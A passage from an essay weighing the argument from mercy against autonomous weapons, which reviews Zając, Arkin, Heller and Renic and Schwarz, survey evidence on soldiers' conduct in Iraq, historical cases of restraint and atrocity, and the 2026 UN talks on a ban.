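Zając argues that most of these objections either reduce to a different objection or ask too much. Some critics say that a machine's way of choosing targets is arbitrary even when the results are lawful. Zając replies that a process which reliably produces lawful results isn't arbitrary, so these critics must doubt that the machines would obey the law. Others say that machines treat people as objects or vermin. He answers that soldiers in combat also treat their enemies as threats, and that vermin, unlike enemy soldiers, are never offered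 the chance to surrender. He replies to Docherty that very few soldiers in history can have killed with a full understanding of a life's value, and that an enemy's right to certain treatment doesn't include a right to have the attacker think certain thoughts.

Only the argument from mercy holds up on its own terms, and Zając suspects that it underlies most of the others. He asks what Heyns would have a soldier do beyond obeying the law, and the only answer he can find is to be merciful sometimes.

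Zając still thinks the argument is far too weak to justify a ban, largely because mercy puts other people at risk. His example is General Ulysses S. Grant. Near the end of the American Civil War, Grant saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge and did not bring up his artillery. He wrote that he "had not the heart" to fire on beaten men in flight, and he hoped to capture them soon. His soldiers had to fight them again over the following week, while he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Ordinary soldiers know much less than Grant did and have no authority to put their comrades at risk, so Zając concludes that their mercy probably does more harm than good on average when their side is fighting for a just cause.

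One general's anxious week is weak evidence for a claim about averages, especially since Grant's gamble paid off. Using the claim to defend machines also creates a tension, because when machines do the fighting at the front, a spared enemy will mostly shoot at machines rather than at anyone's comrades. Civilians may still be at risk, and the war may last longer. But the danger to comrades, which Zając stresses most, shrinks as machines take over, so by his own reasoning an army of machines can take the risk of showing mercy far more often than an army of men can.

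He accepts this for child soldiers, whom he regards as wholly innocent. A commander with human troops must weigh a child's life against the equally innocent life of a soldier, but a commander with machines need not. Zając treats "slave soldiers" the same way. These are people who fight because someone has credibly threatened to kill them and their families, which he thinks describes many Islamic State recruits and most, if not all, North Korean troops. He calls the lack of mercy for both groups "a genuine concern", but he thinks that rules of engagement can largely address it and that too few people are involved to outweigh the lives the machines would save.

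He also predicts that the problem will fade because machines would beat ordinary troops so thoroughly that nobody would send children or unwilling conscripts against them, just as armies gave up cavalry charges once they faced machine guns. But armies kept sending infantry, many of them conscripts, against machine guns throughout the First World War. North Korea, his own example, sent thousands of soldiers in late 2024 to fight Ukrainian forces that were using drones on a huge scale, although people steered most of those drones. A child with a radio can also serve as a scout without having to beat a machine in a fight, and she becomes more useful in that role if the machines are programmed to spare her.

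### Weapons aimed at people

Some of the proposals campaigners made in 2026 are narrower than the ban Zając rejected. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), published on the ICRC's law blog in August, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the same blog on 3 December, urges a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

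The argument from mercy supports a ban on machines that hunt individual people much better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. Mercy is shown to people, so an army that uses Harpies against radars gives up very little of it. Zając objected that mercy could not justify outlawing "an extremely broad category of weapons", and the narrower ban would cover fewer weapons and restrict armies less. The boundary between targeting people and targeting equipment is blurred, because tanks have crews, and the British helicopter pilots who circled over the Iraqi tanks were sparing the men inside.

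In a 2025 paper, the ICRC objects that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use them and the dignity of the people attacked. If Zając is right that most objections based on dignity are either appeals to mercy or reducible to something else, mercy matters more to the ICRC's case than its wording suggests.

A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (Keaten, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*), but no commitment to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC (2026) called the outcome a "failure to launch negotiations". The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional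 Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban on weapons that target people.

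## How often do soldiers show mercy, and do human atrocities defeat the argument?

The argument from mercy requires only a few examples of soldiers who held their fire, and Walzer gives five. But how much an army would lose by sending machines instead depends on how common such restraint is, and on what else soldiers do when frightened or angry. Nobody has measured how often soldiers spare an enemy, though there is more evidence about how often they behave badly.

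### Counting the men who did not fire

The best-known figure comes from S. L. A. Marshall, the military writer whom Walzer mentions. Marshall interviewed American infantrymen after combat in the Second World War and concluded that only about 15 to 20 per cent of riflemen were able or willing to fire. The roboticist Noel Sharkey repeats the figure in *Killing Made Easy* but warns that critics have attacked Marshall's methods. If the figure is right, about four in five soldiers either did not shoot at an enemy they could see or shot over his head.

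The figure does not deserve much trust. Marshall said he had questioned some 400 companies of about 125 men each, or about 50,000 soldiers. History News Network reports that the military historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's records and concluded that this systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea as a young lieutenant. Brennan remembered Marshall putting open-ended questions to about half a dozen tired men and taking a few cryptic notes. Firing came up only incidentally. Chambers thinks the interviews were a good way to reconstruct a battle but that the percentage was "probably a guess".

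Sharkey also cites hit rates, mostly from the historian Richard Holmes, as signs that soldiers avoid killing. At Wissembourg in 1870, the French fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them, or one for every 119 shots. British soldiers surrounded by Zulu warriors hit with one round in thirteen at point-blank range. After Gettysburg, in the American Civil War, 90 per cent of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the field were still loaded, and one had been loaded twenty-three times without being fired.

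Fear and poor aim explain most of this at least as well. The British soldiers were about to die, so they probably didn't miss out of tenderness towards the Zulus. A man who reloads straight after each shot will usually have a loaded musket in his hands when he falls. One who rams twenty-three charges down the barrel has probably failed to notice, in the noise, that his weapon isn't going off. If he only wanted to avoid killing anyone, he could aim high. Sharkey treats fear and resistance to killing as separate obstacles, but we would expect a low hit rate from either.

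Even if soldiers really are reluctant to kill, that reluctance is not mercy. A soldier who can't bring himself to shoot anybody has not decided to spare a particular man, whereas Walzer's witnesses did shoot at other times.

That leaves the memoirs, which show that mercy happens but not how often. A soldier who shot a bathing man without a second thought had no story to tell, so memoirs may exaggerate how common mercy is. But a soldier who disobeyed orders by letting an enemy go had good reason to keep quiet. Orwell may have been right that such things happen all the time, but better evidence would come from an anonymous survey asking soldiers how often they chose not to fire on a lawful target in their sights.

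### Better than the average soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that people hold autonomous weapons to the wrong standard. The weapons will make mistakes, he says, but they need only behave better than the average soldier. In a passage Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz quote in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), he writes that engineers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment" or that cause anger and frustration. To show how low the human standard is, he cites a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07. Final Report* (2006).

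The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) says that the commanding general in Iraq requested the study, which was mainly about mental health, and that the team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006. The Army's own summary, Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), reports a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, as well as focus groups, and says that this was the first such team to examine ethical behaviour. Jelinek's *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007) reports that officials told the Associated Press they had picked the units with the most combat exposure. The sample therefore leaned towards the troops most likely to have trouble.

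Human Rights First published figures showing that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and that 17 per cent of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of marines said torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life.

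The reports of actual conduct are milder. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the answers of the 1,320 soldiers. Thirty-seven per cent said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13 per cent had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent had hit or kicked a non-combatant without need. Six per cent also said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement to get the mission done. Harben's summary puts the share of troops who mistreated non-combatants at about 10 per cent, counting property damage and blows but not insults. By the same count, the share for soldiers alone must be at least 13 per cent.

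Warner and colleagues say 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Time quotes a figure of 55 per cent. Soldiers who skipped the question may account for the gap, since the 581 who said they would report a comrade make up 55 per cent of about 1,056 people. On either figure, a great many soldiers would not commit to reporting a comrade.

This partly supports Arkin, since troops with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and a machine does not get angry. But the misconduct figures cover damaging property and hitting people, and comparing soldiers with weapons would require a rate of unlawful killing. None of the ethics questions that Warner and colleagues reproduce is about sparing an enemy. Arkin's standard also leaves out mercy, although it counts soldiers' misconduct.

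The human standard that a machine would have to beat can also rise. In late 2007 commanders in one American division began teaching battlefield ethics in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared surveys from one brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no comparison group of untrained soldiers, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, if such brief training achieved half of that improvement, a machine that behaved better than the average soldier of 2006 might not behave better than the average trained soldier.

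### Rage and obedience

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) generalizes Arkin's point. He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his rage and fear, and that no such soldier exists. Decades of psychological research show that bias, exhaustion and emotion badly distort decisions, most of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

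Heller makes three replies to people who say that machines lack compassion. The first is that obeying the law doesn't require compassion. This is probably true, but it doesn't address the argument from mercy, which concerns enemies whom the law leaves unprotected. The second, which Zając shares, is that compassion can have bad results in combat. The third, which matters most here, is that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good. That may well be so, but it is a judgement made without any count of the people whom compassion saves.

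Renic and Schwarz accept that hatred and fear drive many atrocities, but they argue that some of the worst killing in history was done without either. In the Second Boer War, for instance, the British organised drives against guerrillas like a shooting party and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They also cleared the countryside of civilians. Systems of this kind sort people into categories and treat everyone in a category alike, whatever each person has done. They also spread responsibility so thinly that few of those involved feel they have killed anyone. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons have the same features by design, and that their defenders make their own idealised comparison, between real soldiers and imaginary machines.

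Real crimes support both sides of the argument. At Haditha in Iraq in 2005, American marines killed 24 civilians after a roadside bomb killed a member of their squad. The marines said they were responding to gunfire, but anger and grief probably explain much of what they did. A machine with sound rules about unarmed people would have had no motive for revenge.

Anger explains much less of what happened in July 1942 at Józefów, in occupied Poland. A German police commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to kill the town's Jews, and he offered to excuse any of his older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at first, though more dropped out after the shooting began. The battalion killed about 1,500 people. Trapp wept over the order but passed it on. Removing emotion from the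 battalion would have saved nobody, and machines under the same orders would have finished the killing sooner, with no refusals.

Opponents of autonomous weapons emphasize such refusals. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fearing that they would turn on him. Refusing to shoot civilians is a duty rather than an act of mercy, but replacing soldiers with machines would remove this check too. Refusals did not stop the shooting at Józefów, where enough men were willing to take part, but they helped defeat the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow.

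Whether machines would reduce atrocities therefore depends heavily on who commands them. An army that issues lawful orders but struggles to control its angriest soldiers has much to gain from weapons that don't act out of anger. But a government planning a massacre would no longer have to rely on soldiers who might refuse. A ban would not easily solve this, since such a government might ignore it while more scrupulous ones complied.

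### What the machines would replace

Major Daniel Davis, an American combat veteran whom Sharkey quotes, wrote in 2007 that a machine "doesn't have compassion and cannot extend mercy". The same is true of artillery shells and landmines. A gunner firing at map coordinates several miles away never sees the man smoking a cigarette, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Sharkey reports former army officer David Grossman's view that artillery caused most of the casualties on Europe's battlefields. An army that replaces shells and mines with autonomous drones gives up almost no mercy, and it may gain some restraint if it programs the drones well.

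Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection to autonomous weapons that would not apply equally to long-range weapons guided by humans. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, and that a commander who sends a machine breaks this bargain. The theory distinguishes a human gunner from an autonomous weapon, but the man in the bath is no more likely to survive a barrage aimed by a person than one aimed by a machine.

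The loss is greater where machines replace people who watch their targets. The crew of a remotely piloted drone may feel all the motives for mercy that Renic describes, because they can see an unsuspecting man on the screen, sometimes for a long time, while in no danger themselves. Yet Sharkey notes that an operator may have very little time to decide whether to veto a strike.

Watching also leaves some crews with moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or seen something they believe was wrong. Renic and Schwarz cite Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers this burden. That is a real benefit, but the conscience that makes an operator suffer after a killing can also stop him from killing, and an army that takes him out of the decision loses that chance of restraint.

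In May 2023, during the war in Ukraine, a Ukrainian drone crew spared Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Anitin pleaded with the drone by gestures, and the crew dropped a note telling him to follow it. He walked behind it into captivity. Because he was surrendering, sparing him was arguably a duty rather than mercy, but it still required people who were willing to understand him.

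A clear view of a fellow human being evidently makes mercy possible, but other operators have used the same view to hunt civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity through drone attacks in Kherson province. The operators had live video of people on foot and in vehicles, and attacked them anyway.

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgement by describing a failure of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander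 at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

He does not conclude that a machine should have decided. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat must read intentions from slight cues, for example to tell whether a child crouching by the road is playing or planting a bomb, and that AI computes without judging. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

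Ramos's story does not support so strong a conclusion. Experienced soldiers with good equipment judged wrongly, and he says an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That supports giving commanders better information. He also claims that the machines' weakness lies in judgement and that more data and computing power won't fix it, but this is a prediction about a technology that has been improving very quickly. The episode is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos could answer for the mistake in a way that a machine could not. It has little to do with mercy, since he believed he was firing at enemies coming to kill his men.

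### An invented comparison

Suppose soldiers and machines each face the same 1,000 encounters. The soldiers spare 10 naked soldiers and unlawfully kill 5 people. The machines spare none of those 10 and unlawfully kill 2 people. The numbers are invented, and everything else about the two forces is equal.

The machines prevent 3 unlawful killings but carry out 10 lawful killings of men whom soldiers would have spared. If every death counts the same, the machines do worse, because they kill 12 of these people and the soldiers kill 5. But most people think it is worse to kill a civilian unlawfully than to kill an enemy combatant. Suppose one unlawful killing is as bad as *w* of these lawful killings. The machines then do better only if 3*w* is greater than 10, so *w* must be more than about 3.3.

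Many people would accept a weight that high. Someone who, like Zając, gives an unjust aggressor's interests no weight would prefer the machines as soon as they killed fewer people unlawfully. But the threshold weight depends on how common mercy is. It falls to a third if soldiers spare only 1 man in the 1,000 encounters, and rises to about 33 if they spare 100. We can't tell from Marshall's figures or the memoirs which is closer to the truth.

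The calculation also leaves out the people whom the spared soldiers later kill. On the earlier rough assumption that each enemy soldier accounts for a fifth of a death on our side, sparing 10 of them leads to 2 more deaths on our side. If a comrade's life counts the same as an enemy's, the threshold drops to about 2.7. Programmed restraint would lower it too. If machines spared 4 of the 10 men, the threshold would be 2, before counting any later deaths.

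Other omitted factors favour the soldiers. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make war easier to start, because a democracy that risks fewer of its own people has less reason to hold back. If so, the number of encounters would rise above 1,000. With 2,500 encounters, machines that unlawfully kill 2 people per 1,000 encounters would kill 5, as many as the soldiers did, and would still have spared nobody. Heller adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect, so this may be an objection to modern war more than to autonomy.

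An average also doesn't show how the killings are distributed. One furious squad can commit atrocities while another nearby may behave well, but machines running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, or all carry out the same criminal order. A rate of 2 in 1,000 from trials under lawful command is of little use for estimating either danger.
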